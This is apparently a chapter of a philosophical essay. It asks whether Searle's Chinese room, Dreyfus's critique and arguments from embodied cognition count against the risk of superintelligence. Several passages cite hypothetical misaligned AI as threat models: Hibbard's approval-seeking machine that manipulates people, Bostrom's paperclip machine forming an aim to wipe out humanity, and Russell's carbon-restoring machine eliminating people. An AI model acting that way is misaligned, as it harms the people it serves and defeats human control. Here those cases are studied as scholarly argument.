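Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used as his example the programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to simulate the human ability to understand stories. He thought his argument applied equally to any other program that simulates human thinking.

Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters the rules specify, and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the man doesn't understand a word of them. The man is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his terms, syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) is not enough for semantics (meaning).

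The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the memorized rules amount to a second mind, which shares the man's brain without his knowing it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) attributes this stalemate to the lack of a definition of understanding, which lets Searle say of any system that it doesn't *really* understand.

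The same paper points out that the rulebook can't be only a finite list of stored answers, because someone could ask in Chinese for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567, or of any other two numbers. The rules must therefore include a method of addition. Searle can accept this, because a man could follow the method by rote and arrive at 12,390 without even knowing that the characters stand for numbers.

The risk argument depends on whether a machine's answers are correct. Searle stipulates that the Chinese room answers questions as well as someone who understands Chinese. So even if his thought experiment shows that excellent performance doesn't prove understanding, it can't show that a lack of understanding makes performance worse.

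### Does a calculator add?

Searle also argues, as he did in his 1990 lecture, that computation exists only relative to an observer. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a blog post, quotes the version in his review. Searle says that a person who adds 2 and 2 is really adding, whatever anyone else thinks, while a pocket calculator doing the same sum only undergoes electrical changes that people interpret as addition. The post dismisses this as "a semantic quibble," since a machine clever enough to argue with us would be no less clever if we refused to call what it did computing.

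Preston takes the argument more seriously in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*. He reconstructs it as follows. Computation consists of operations on symbols, and symbols depend on someone who treats them as symbols, so computation does too. The content of a thought does not depend on an outside interpreter, so computation can't give a thought its content.

Preston thinks "observer" is the wrong word, because watching a laptop makes no difference to whether it computes. In his view, it computes because its designers once assigned 0s and 1s to physical states, such as low and high voltages. He compares it to a banknote, which is currency because a central bank gave it that status, whatever its holder thinks.

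A simple circuit shows what depends on the assignment. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high.

| Input A | Input B | Output | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| High | High | High | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

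If high voltage means 1, the circuit computes "and," because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage means 0, the same circuit computes "or," because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. The wiring fits both readings equally well. But suppose the output controls a door lock that opens when the voltage is high. The door then opens only when both inputs are high, which is one case out of four, and we can predict this without choosing between "and" and "or."

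Other critics argue that computation can be real even if it depends on an interpreter. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi compared information to food. Whether something is food depends on the eater as well as the substance, but sand is never food. The biologist John Maynard Smith had made a related point in a 1990 exchange of letters with Searle in the same magazine. He wrote that a computer can simulate digestion, but a digestive tract is not a computer because nobody can use it to simulate the weather.

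The argument has returned in the debate over whether AI could be conscious. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a paper on Google DeepMind's website, Lerchner (2026) calls symbolic computation a "mapmaker-dependent description." On this account, a being with experiences first has to divide continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Lerchner's conclusion against philosophers such as Piccinini, who hold that some mechanisms really compute because of how their parts are organized. Bishop and Nasuto reply that someone still has to decide which states to distinguish, where the system ends and how its states correspond to steps of the computation.

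They seem at least partly right, since the circuit's wiring doesn't determine whether it computes "and" or "or." But their argument is about what could make a system conscious. Deciding what a machine computes affects only how we describe it, so a program that shuts down a power grid does so under any description.

### From no understanding to no danger

Searle anticipated the reply that only behavior matters. If a computer can fly airplanes, drive cars and win at chess, he wrote, it doesn't matter whether it is conscious. But he thought a *malicious* superintelligence was different, because its malice would have to be real, and real malice requires consciousness.

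Hibbard answers that here too the danger lies in the behavior. Google has worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, presumably not because it thinks they intend harm. Hibbard also describes dangers that involve no malice. For example, a machine that acts to win people's approval might change the people because that is easier than doing what they want.

He is less fair to another passage, in which Searle calls behavior "irrelevant" if the inner processes that produce it are wrong. Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, which does depend on getting those processes right. The claim would be strange if it were about safety, where behavior matters.

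Searle grants in his review that a person could program robots to kill everyone they saw, and that such robots would be deadly without any desires of their own. Ned O'Gorman, who was not reassured by the review, quotes this passage in The Hedgehog Review (2014). The concession brings Searle close to Bostrom, whose paperclip machine isn't malicious either. Searle's point is that a person would have chosen the killing. But Bostrom's machine also gets its goal from a person, and it only has to work out that killing people would help it make paperclips. Searle needs to explain why a machine without real desires couldn't work this out.

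In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström argues that chess programs already do something similar. He accepts for the sake of argument that a computer has no real desires, and uses "z-desire" ("z" for "zombie") for whatever plays the same role in the machine. A chess program's ultimate z-desire is to win. It plays many fast games against itself and keeps the settings that lead to wins. It might thus come to value having both rooks on the c-file with certain pawn structures, although no programmer told it to. The program would still move its rooks there even though this is only a z-desire. Häggström sees no reason why a superintelligent paperclip machine couldn't form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way.

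The chess program only shows that unplanned intermediate aims can arise on a board. Whether they could arise in the outside world depends on how capable the machine is, which is a different matter from whether it is conscious. Häggström's second argument starts from Searle's admission that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behavior of a human brain. Human beings can come to want humanity dead and act on it, so a computer that duplicated their behavior could act the same way. Searle would have to accept this conclusion or withdraw his admission.

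One commenter in Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an online discussion, criticizes the evidence in Searle's review. Searle compares human thought with a laptop's spell-checker and concludes that it would never make sense to attribute psychological states to any computational system. A spell-checker does very little, so it is a poor guide to every possible program.

Searle's view of machines also allows for the danger. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he accepted that people might be able to build a thinking machine from silicon chips or vacuum tubes, provided it did more than run the right program. It would have to reproduce whatever in brains causes consciousness, just as an artificial heart actually pumps blood. A superintelligence of this kind would have real motives by his standards, and they could be malicious. The review's argument therefore applies at most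 to machines that do nothing more than run a program.

Selmer Bringsjord published a refutation of Searle's case against Bostrom and Floridi. *What your computer still can't know* (Pietarinen 2016) defends Searle. Pietarinen argues that Turing machines can't compute "consequential information" unless someone observes their output, because information belongs to signs, and signs need minds to interpret them. Even if this is a good account of meaning, it doesn't make a superintelligence safe. People would read its output, which would meet Pietarinen's condition. A program can also do harm before anyone interprets its output, as when a trading program empties a bank account before anyone reads its log.

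### Could performance require understanding?

Searle's objection would be much stronger if a lack of understanding made machines less capable. Someone might argue that a system can cope with truly new situations only if it grasps what its words refer to. If that were right, programs that understood nothing would fail at some important tasks and could not be superintelligent.

The Chinese room can't support this argument, because the room never fails at conversation. If such a room is possible even in principle, then holding a conversation in Chinese doesn't require understanding Chinese. Searle didn't seem to endorse the argument either. In his 1990 letter, he had no doubt that people could in principle build computers that "exceed human beings in many kinds of activities," and he compared them to motorcycles, which outrun any sprinter. He wasn't granting that superintelligence in Bostrom's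 sense is possible, since that requires exceeding humans in "virtually all domains of interest," but he gave no reason for a limit.

Since then, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Either solving it didn't require understanding, or the model has some. In both cases, the result gives little support to the idea that programs will stop improving because they don't understand what they are doing.

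Consciousness might still serve a function in people. Searle regarded it as a feature of the brain that causes behavior, much as a table's solidity is a feature of its molecules that lets it hold up a plate. If so, a person whose brain lacked consciousness would behave differently. But it doesn't follow that a machine would need consciousness to serve the same function. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a human arm stops working without blood, while a robot arm never needed any.

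They guess that a superintelligence would probably not be conscious, but say their argument doesn't depend on that. A machine that covered the Earth with its factories would kill everyone whether or not it felt anything.

*Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* gives examples of steering and prediction without any apparent experience, such as Deep Blue and the stock market. Another is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which would be superhuman at a vast range of problems. Its whole procedure fits into a one-line equation with no step that looks like having an experience. AIXI is the most general of these examples but also the least realistic, since nobody can build it. It shows that steering doesn't require consciousness in principle, but consciousness might still be the only practical way to steer well with limited resources, as a brain must.

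### How consciousness could still affect the risk

VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, treats intelligence and consciousness as separate axes on a graph. By consciousness he means subjective experience, or what it feels like to be something. He imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI conscious without making it more intelligent. The AI would be no more able to wipe out humanity than before, so he concludes that the risk depends directly on intelligence and not on consciousness. He quotes Stuart Russell, who argues that if we analyzed a program and predicted that running it would destroy the human race, learning that it would also be conscious wouldn't change the prediction.

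VanRullen names two ways in which consciousness could matter indirectly:

- **Alignment by consciousness.** A machine with feelings of its own might empathize with people and so avoid harming them. This would lower the risk.
- **Conscious supremacy.** Some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning, might be out of reach without consciousness. Companies competing to build more capable AI would then end up building conscious AI, perhaps by accident, and the most dangerous machines would also be conscious ones.

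He presents both as possibilities, and the evidence for the first is weak. Humans are conscious and capable of empathy, but as VanRullen notes, they also built nuclear weapons. A conscious machine might have feelings so unlike ours that it had no sympathy for us. It could even be more dangerous than an unconscious one if people mistreated it.

Conscious supremacy would supply the premise that Searle's objection lacks. VanRullen assumes that the right program could be conscious, so on his account conscious supremacy raises the risk. Searle denied this. If he was right, and if superintelligence requires consciousness, then no program could be superintelligent merely by being the right program. That would be an argument against the usual picture of the danger, though engineers might still build a conscious machine by other means. But nobody has shown that any cognitive task requires consciousness,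 and computers now do well at several tasks that people once thought might require it.

### Biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses "biological naturalism", Searle's name for his own position, for the view that consciousness depends on being alive. Seth argues that brains don't divide into software and hardware as computers do. For example, some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away their own metabolic waste. A silicon part that did everything such a neuron does would need a metabolism too. This is a problem for Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing a brain's neurons one at a time, which assumes that suitable replacements are possible.

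If Seth is right, the constitution claim is false, and even a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would feel nothing. Bishop and Nasuto hold a similar view. They tie consciousness to metabolism but leave open that people could create it artificially. Lerchner doesn't require anything biological, but holds that if an artificial system were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical makeup, not its program. *Computation enables action*, a 2026 reply to Lerchner, argues that it would be absurd for AI consciousness to be impossible, since there is nothing magical about brains. This overlooks that Lerchner accepts that a machine could be conscious and denies only that its program could make it so.

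None of these views counts against the simulation claim or the performance claim. Lerchner's subtitle says that AI "can simulate" consciousness, and Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain. According to VanRullen, Seth separates intelligence from consciousness, so Seth can deny that a machine feels anything without denying that it could outthink us. The argument about observers also targets cognitivism, but the risk argument doesn't depend on cognitivism.

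### Floridi's two churches

Floridi, the other author in Searle's review, agreed with him that computers don't think and was exasperated to be treated as a believer. His *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015) describes the debate as a quarrel between two churches. Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is coming and may dominate humanity. "AItheists," among whom he counts Searle, reason that computers are Turing machines, that Turing machines only manipulate symbols, and that there is therefore nothing to discuss or worry about.

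Floridi argues against the AItheists that machines don't have to think to change the world. They do more and more things better than people while remaining "no cleverer than a toaster," just as a dishwasher washes dishes without knowing what a plate is. He thinks people should worry about how other people will use these machines.

Floridi is even harsher about the Singularitarians. He agrees that a superintelligence would put us in deep trouble, but says the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. In his view true AI, meaning something like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that seems to have a mind of its own, is logically possible but "utterly implausible," because nobody has any idea how to engineer it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require a machine to have a mind of its own. If machines that understand nothing keep overtaking people at more tasks,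 as Floridi expects, they could meet Bostrom's definition without becoming true AI in Floridi's sense.

Floridi does argue that machines will overtake people only to a limited extent. He says machines succeed largely because people have adapted the world to them by filling it with devices and data. Landing an aircraft, for instance, takes a great deal of memory and processing but no understanding. A machine that depended on such surroundings might fail outside them. This argument is less persuasive now than it was in 2015, because language models can work from documents and instructions that people wrote for each other. It is still a better kind of objection than Searle's, because it gives a reason to expect machines to fail at something.

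## The objection that cognition needs a living body

Searle's Chinese room gives perfect answers, so his objection offers no way to predict what a machine will get wrong. Supporters of embodied and enactive cognition hold that thinking depends on a body, or on a living being's active dealings with its surroundings. If they are right, a program in a data center should fail at some things that people find easy, and faster chips won't help. Unlike Searle's, their objection disputes the performance claim, and anyone can check it against what machines do.

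### Dreyfus and the rules of common sense

In the early 1960s, students at MIT told a young philosophy teacher, Hubert Dreyfus, that computers had made the theories of knowledge he was teaching obsolete. RAND, a research organization, then hired him to evaluate the AI program led by Newell and Simon. It released his pessimistic report in 1965 over their objections, and he went on to write *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, sets out four assumptions that Dreyfus found in the rule-based AI of that period:

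- The biological assumption: the brain processes symbols by rules, much as a computer's hardware carries out a program.
- The psychological assumption: human thinking consists of manipulating symbols by formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption: formal rules that don't depend on context can express everything people know. A machine could then behave intelligently by following the rules, even if people don't think that way.
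- The ontological assumption: the world, as far as people can know it, consists of separate facts that are independent of each other.

Dreyfus thought that scientists had neither established nor refuted the first two assumptions. He concentrated on the epistemological assumption because all rule-based AI relied on it.

Dreyfus's main argument concerns when to apply a rule. Suppose a computer has one rule for interpreting "hot" as "at a high temperature" and another for interpreting it as "peppery." It needs a further rule to choose between them, such as picking "peppery" if the text mentions a spicy dish. But a text about Mexican food can also mention a hot plate, so the further rule has exceptions, and the computer needs yet another rule to recognize them. Dreyfus thought the need for further rules would never end, and that people avoid the problem because they grasp a situation as a whole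 before they pick out any separate facts in it.

Everyday problems also lack the clear goals of chess. Someone who has locked the keys in the car might want the keys, the car or just a way home. Nobody could list in advance all the facts that might help, such as a window left ajar or a wire hanger in the street.

The history of rule-based AI mostly supports Dreyfus. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the CYC project to write down common sense as more than a million assertions, such as "People normally wear underwear." According to Brey, the finished collection was useful for some tasks, but nobody still expected it to solve machine translation. The chess computer Deep Blue is evidence against Dreyfus, who had denied that rule-based systems could reach the level of real experts. Brey replies that chess is unusually easy to treat as a search through a limited set of possibilities.

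### Which assumptions survive

Writers on superintelligence do not need the biological and psychological assumptions. Even whole brain emulation requires only that a computer could simulate a brain, which might be possible although the brain follows no rules of its own.

The original form of the epistemological assumption lost support along with rule-based AI, because few people still expect programmers to write out common sense. Anyone who expects superintelligence from software still needs the weaker assumption that some program could produce the right behavior, even if nobody can say what it has learned. A trained neural network follows formal rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of these rules is about hot plates or peppers, so Dreyfus's endless series of rules doesn't arise in the same way.

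The ontological assumption now appears mainly in idealized theory. AIXI, for example, models its entire environment as a computable process that sends it observations and rewards.

Dreyfus found neural networks much closer to his own view of intelligence, but he was pessimistic about them too. A network has to generalize from the right past experiences when it handles a new case. For example, a network trained only on examples of apples indoors would have to work out whether apples are also edible outdoors. Almost any piece of knowledge could be relevant, so Brey infers that a network would need millions of processing units to generalize as well as a person, when existing networks had at most thousands. To acquire the knowledge, it would apparently also need a humanlike body and something like a childhood. Developers have since built very large networks, mostly without such a body or childhood,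 so today's language models are a good test of whether the body was necessary.

### Learning to think with a body

Brey finds it unclear whether Dreyfus meant that intelligence is partly located in the body or only that it can't develop without one. The first idea is plausible for catching a ball, where the nerves, senses and muscles might form a single system. It is much less plausible for arithmetic, because paralyzed people can still calculate.

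The second idea has more support. Children first use numbers to talk about objects they can see and handle, and abstract reasoning may grow out of skills such as grouping objects or anticipating what a push will do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain structures behind thought are closely linked to those that control the senses and movement. Everyday language also describes abstract things in physical terms, as when someone "grasps" an idea.

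All this evidence is about how people come to think, so it can't rule out a different route for machines. Mitchell uses it to criticize forecasts that treat human-level AI as a matter of matching the brain's computing power. One of her examples is Joe Carlsmith's estimate that $10^{15}$ operations per second would probably be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. "No body needed!" she comments. The estimate leaves the body out, but it also leaves open where the software would come from, and a body might be one way to get it.

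Mitchell also doubts that there is any "pure" intelligence apart from emotion, culture and the needs of a body. She applies this doubt to Bostrom's paperclip machine and to Russell's example of a machine that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to eliminate people. She thinks both examples assume a machine that is superintelligent but lacks basic common sense. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating pure rationality from the emotions and biases that shape people's goals.

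She stops short of calling such a machine incoherent, and she lists as an open question how far the parts of human cognition can be separated. Russell's machine needn't lack common sense, since it could know exactly what people meant and still pursue its objective. If intelligence requires emotions, a superintelligence would presumably have some, but emotions, cultures and bodies didn't make history's conquerors safe.

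### Bishop's counter

In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop (2020) predicts that programs will never transfer knowledge smoothly between domains, because they understand nothing. His case rests on the Chinese room, an argument from mathematical logic, and an argument of his own that he calls "Dancing with Pixies." He mentions embodied cognition only in a footnote, as a promising alternative.

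In this last argument, Bishop imagines a robot whose control program is supposedly conscious. If we record everything the robot's sensors detect during some period, the program's run becomes a single fixed sequence of states. A digital counter also goes through a sequence, such as 000000, 000001, 000002 and so on, and we can pair each state of the program with the counter's state at the same step. If going through the right sequence is enough for consciousness, the counter was conscious too, and with a suitable pairing so is a rock. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no program is conscious merely because it runs.

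The argument resembles Searle's claim that his wall was running WordStar, and it doesn't concern performance. The counter matches the program only on the one run that somebody recorded. If a chair had been elsewhere, the program would have steered the robot around it, while the counter would have kept counting.

In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop concludes from these arguments that meaning, purpose and creativity must come from the human body and human society, since computation can't supply them. Putting a program into a "conventional tin can robot" would not be enough, in his view. But even if a program can't be conscious, it might still apply knowledge from one domain to another, so his prediction also depends on the premise that this requires consciousness.

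### Software, hardware and cells

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to the very idea of intelligent software. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind moved the body through the pineal gland in the brain. Bennett accuses AI researchers of a similar "computational dualism," in which software is the mind and hardware is the body. If $f_1$ is a program, $f_2$ is whatever interprets it and $f_3$ is the world where it has to succeed, its performance depends on

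$$f_3(f_2(f_1)).$$

A claim about the intelligence of $f_1$ alone is therefore subjective, because the same program could behave differently under another interpreter. His main evidence is Leike and Hutter's finding that AIXI's score depends on the choice of reference machine.

Bennett's alternative starts from one piece of the world, such as a computer or an animal. The "vocabulary" of that piece is the set of facts that can hold there. A statement is any set of these facts that can be true together, and its completions are all the statements that include it. A policy is a statement that limits which outputs the system may choose, and it is correct if it allows exactly the right ones. When several policies are correct, Bennett recommends the "weakest," the one with the most completions.

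For example, a robot's vocabulary might have four facts, which can occur in any combination: it pushes, the door is red, the light is on, and it is raining. Every door so far has been red and has opened when pushed. The policy "push" has 8 completions, because each of the other three facts can be included or left out. The policy "push, and the door is red" has only 4. Both policies work on red doors, but "push" will also work on the first blue one.

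Bennett measures how far a vocabulary allows such general policies by taking the number of completions of the weakest correct policy and subtracting the number of correct outputs. Here the weakest correct policy has 8 completions, and 4 outputs are correct (the statements that include both the push and the red door), so the result is $8-4=4$. Intelligence at a task reaches its upper bound when the vocabulary makes this number as large as possible and the policy used is the weakest correct one. Bennett concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

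That may be true in comparison with AIXI, but Bennett gives no reason to think the bound is close to human ability. Real machines fall short of the bound because their vocabularies are finite, and people presumably do too. The proof also assumes that every task is equally likely, whereas the world may favor some kinds of task. The argument doesn't require a living body either, since Bennett allows an ordinary computer to be the body. His point about interpreters is correct, but engineers work hard to make a program behave the same way on different computers, and the risk argument is about programs running on real hardware.

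The biologist Johannes Jaeger sees a much deeper difference between computers and living things. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, points out that a cell's software can't be separated from its hardware. Its DNA encodes the enzymes that read the DNA, and those enzymes fold into working shapes only inside an already functioning cell. It is as if the tape of a Turing machine had to build the scanner that reads it. Bennett treats everything in the world as computation, but Jaeger thinks that most physical processes compute nothing and that only our simulations of them do.

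Jaeger calls this self-manufacture "autopoiesis" and thinks it gives even a bacterium a goal of its own, which is to stay alive, whereas a program's goals always come from someone else. The difference is real, but where a goal comes from has little to do with how well something pursues it. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows an aircraft even though its goal came from an engineer.

### Coconuts and engine blocks

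The most detailed argument that machines without life will *perform* worse comes from Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. It concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a being with goals. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. In outline, they argue:

- Any object has an indefinite number of uses, and nobody can list them all in advance.
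- One use doesn't follow logically from another.
- An algorithm can only work with the categories that its design or its data supply.
- So an algorithm can't discover a truly new use, and general intelligence requires this ability.

They illustrate this with a robot that has to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block it has been using as a paperweight. If the robot bumps into the block at random, it might register that the block is hard and sharp, but it has no way of knowing that sharpness will help with the coconut and that moving the block to the left won't. If the solution takes several steps, the robot also can't tell whether it is making progress until it happens to finish. They compare a program's world to a set of LEGO bricks, which can be combined in a vast number of ways, all determined by how the bricks fit together. Someone with scissors and sticky tape can use the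 bricks in ways that aren't among those combinations.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument from tools to everything an organism has to notice. Organisms live in a "large world," where clues are scarce and most problems are poorly defined, whereas algorithms operate in a "small world," where someone has already defined the problem. Before a program can search for a solution, it needs a list of the features that matter. Finding those features takes another search, which needs its own list, and so on without end, which is the same problem Dreyfus raised about rules.

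Both arguments move too quickly from the lack of a complete list to the inability to find something new. Nobody can list every English sentence, but a program can write one that nobody has written before. Roli and colleagues would call this a mere recombination of familiar parts. But cracking a coconut on an engine block is also a recombination, and they concede that an ordinary planning program could find it from three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. A machine with enough general knowledge of this kind could improvise a great deal. The endless series of searches is as much a problem for people as for machines, unless people have a way to stop it that machines can't share. Evolution and experience might give people their first sense of what matters, and training might do the same for a network.

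Roli and colleagues reply that a network's designers still choose its training data and its measure of success. They also hold that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, not on its own history. In the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a commenter answers that language models have plenty of history in the gigabytes of weights they learned in training. This is a fair answer to the claim about inputs, but it doesn't explain how a model could choose its own measure of success.

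The critics' concessions matter more to the risk argument. Roli and colleagues allow that powerful AI with "quite impressive and general abilities" may be possible. They compare the limit they describe to Gödel's theorem, which showed that arithmetic contains truths its formal rules can't prove, and note that such truths rarely come up in practice. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm might mimic the ability to pick out what is relevant, though never completely. If a machine's failures are that rare, it could lack what these critics mean by general intelligence and still outperform people at nearly everything.

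### What machines without bodies do now

The critics expect machines to fail at somewhat different things:

- Dreyfus expected rule-based programs to fail at using context, and expected networks without bodies to fail at generalizing as people do.
- Mitchell thought in 2021 that nobody knew how to give machines common sense or the ability to carry lessons over to new situations. She did not call either impossible.
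- Bishop expected a person working with an AI always to be more powerful than the AI alone.
- Jaeger expected machines to go on reasoning, learning and solving well-defined problems, but to fail at common sense, ambiguity, setting goals and finding new ways to represent a problem.

In 2001, Brey could still write that no program understood natural language well, interpreted images, steered a robot through a messy environment or solved creative problems. Language models now easily tell a hot plate from a hot sauce, a skill they learned mostly from text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which surely counts as a creative problem. Bishop's prediction about partnerships has probably failed in chess, where a human adviser now has little to offer the best programs.

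The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games come closer to testing what Jaeger has in mind, because they have no instructions and players have to work out what matters. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly when it could reuse its earlier reasoning. Jaeger could fairly answer that a puzzle game is still a small world, since a designer decided in advance everything that can happen in it.

Real software work is messier, because requests can be vague and the cause of a fault can be almost anywhere. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, perhaps sometimes because they didn't notice what was relevant. But their estimated success rate had doubled in seven months, which would be surprising if they had already reached a permanent limit.

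Jaeger still holds his view, and the notes to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (July 2026) describe the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between living things and AI. The best current evidence for his view is the TASTE experiment, in which Claude Fable 5 did only a little better than guessing at picking the research proposals that experienced researchers preferred. But that result is above chance, so it looks like a weak ability that could improve.

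All these results come from tasks done on a screen. Mitchell cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to get computers to do well on intelligence tests than to get them to perceive and move like a one-year-old. Self-driving cars took longer than expected for roughly this reason. In 2018 someone close to Waymo, a company that develops them, complained that "the edge cases are endless." Bishop quotes this as a sign of a permanent gap. By 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, although its cars could ask remote staff for advice. The unusual cases may be endless, but a car can evidently handle enough of them to be useful.

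Driving is a narrow skill, and doing laundry in a stranger's house would be a harder test. A defender of superintelligence could exclude laundry as not a cognitive task, but that would be a convenient choice if skilled movement takes as much intelligence as Moravec thought. A machine that could outthink everyone but couldn't fold a shirt would then have a real gap in its intelligence, though that gap probably wouldn't make it safe.

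### Birds, aircraft and borrowed experience

Defenders of AI often compare thinking with flying. A bird's feathers, hollow bones and flapping wings work closely together, but engineers built faster flying machines without copying them. In the same way, a machine might not need the body that supports human thought. Aircraft still need lift, however, so the comparison helps the defenders only if the body is to thinking as feathers are to flying, which critics deny. The success of text-trained systems in mathematics and programming supports the defenders in those fields, but it is much weaker evidence about physical skill.

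Critics can answer that these systems do rely on bodies, because the people who wrote the training text drew on a lifetime of physical and social experience. A language model can describe what happens to a dropped glass because millions of people have seen one fall, and some have written about it. *From artificial to organic*, an article about digital health, describes the intelligence of AI as a reflection of the "organic intellect" behind its data. People also choose the tasks and usually know what a good answer looks like.

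Much of what language models know probably does come from people's experience, but the models can still use it. Most people's knowledge of volcanoes is also secondhand. A machine that learned to break into computers from people's notes is no less of a threat to a hospital's network than one that learned from its own experience.

Borrowing from people matters less because it doesn't strictly limit machines to what people already know, at least in mathematics. The solution to the cycle double cover conjecture was not in anybody's notes. AlphaZero borrowed even less, since it learned chess without studying any human games. A chess program can easily generate its own experience because the rules determine exactly what each move does. Nursing and plumbing have no comparably simple rules, much of the skill has never been written down, and practice happens in real time.

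*Shared worlds, shared minds*, a 2025 article on embodied AI, raises a related concern about "world models," internal models that predict what will happen next. Animals build theirs by acting, since even looking involves moving the eyes, whereas generative AI systems learn theirs passively from data others collected. This is a good description of the first stage of training a language model. It fits coding agents less well, because they can run a program, see it fail and try something else, though only inside a computer. If acting in the physical world turns out to be essential, developers can give AI systems robot bodies. Mitchell's evidence gives no reason to think this couldn't work, but Bishop and Jaeger both deny that a robot body would be enough.

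### If the critics are right

Jaeger calls artificial superintelligence "an unrealistic myth," but he accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks, and he wants the debate to focus on the dangers of existing AI. Bishop agrees that computers will keep improving at particular tasks, and he worries most about weapons that choose their own targets. He fears that if both Koreas guarded their border with armed robots, a minor incursion could escalate into a serious and possibly nuclear confrontation. He gives a harmless example of such escalation from 2011, when two automatic pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until a scholarly book about flies cost about $23.7 million.

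These critics also leave open the possibility of creating general intelligence by biological means. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory, and Roli and colleagues suggest that engineers might build robots from living cells. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would cover such a creature if it were capable enough. Roli and colleagues worry about this idea because an AGI that really chose its own goals would not share ours by design, and people might be unable to control it.

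## What computation cannot do, and whether minds can differ in kind

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Such a limit applies to all programs, so it would support a much stronger objection to superintelligence than a list of things today's machines do badly. But if the brain is a computer, the limit applies to people too. An objection based on such a limit therefore has to show either that people aren't subject to it, or that it rules out superintelligence even though it didn't prevent human intelligence from evolving.

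### Gödel's theorem and the mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that a limit on machines does not apply to people. They rely on a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and exact rules for deriving theorems from them. A machine can apply such rules by rote. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

The logician Kurt Gödel encoded statements about proofs as statements about whole numbers. For any formal system F that includes simple arithmetic, he could then construct a sentence G that means, in effect, "F does not prove this sentence." If F proved G, then G would be false. That proof could be checked within F, so F would also prove that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

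In *Minds, machines and Gödel*, Lucas (1961) argued that every machine is a concrete version of some formal system. He inferred that any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic is unable to produce some formula as true, even though we can see that it is true. Adding that formula to the machine's axioms would create a larger system with another formula of the same kind. Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

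Penrose's version is about the reasoner's own mind. According to a summary in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, it runs roughly as follows:

- Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
- I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false conclusion. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
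- I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
- But F′ can't prove that sentence, so F didn't capture all my powers of reasoning after all.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if an argument like this worked, the computational theory of mind would be false, and it would be impossible, even in principle, to build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans.

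The standard reply is that people don't know that they are consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F itself can normally prove that. A person gets further than F only by also knowing that F is consistent. That may be easy for a small textbook system, but a system that described everything a particular mathematician could prove would presumably be far too complicated for her to see that it contained no contradiction. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic on principles he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell pointed out in a 1902 letter that they led to a contradiction.

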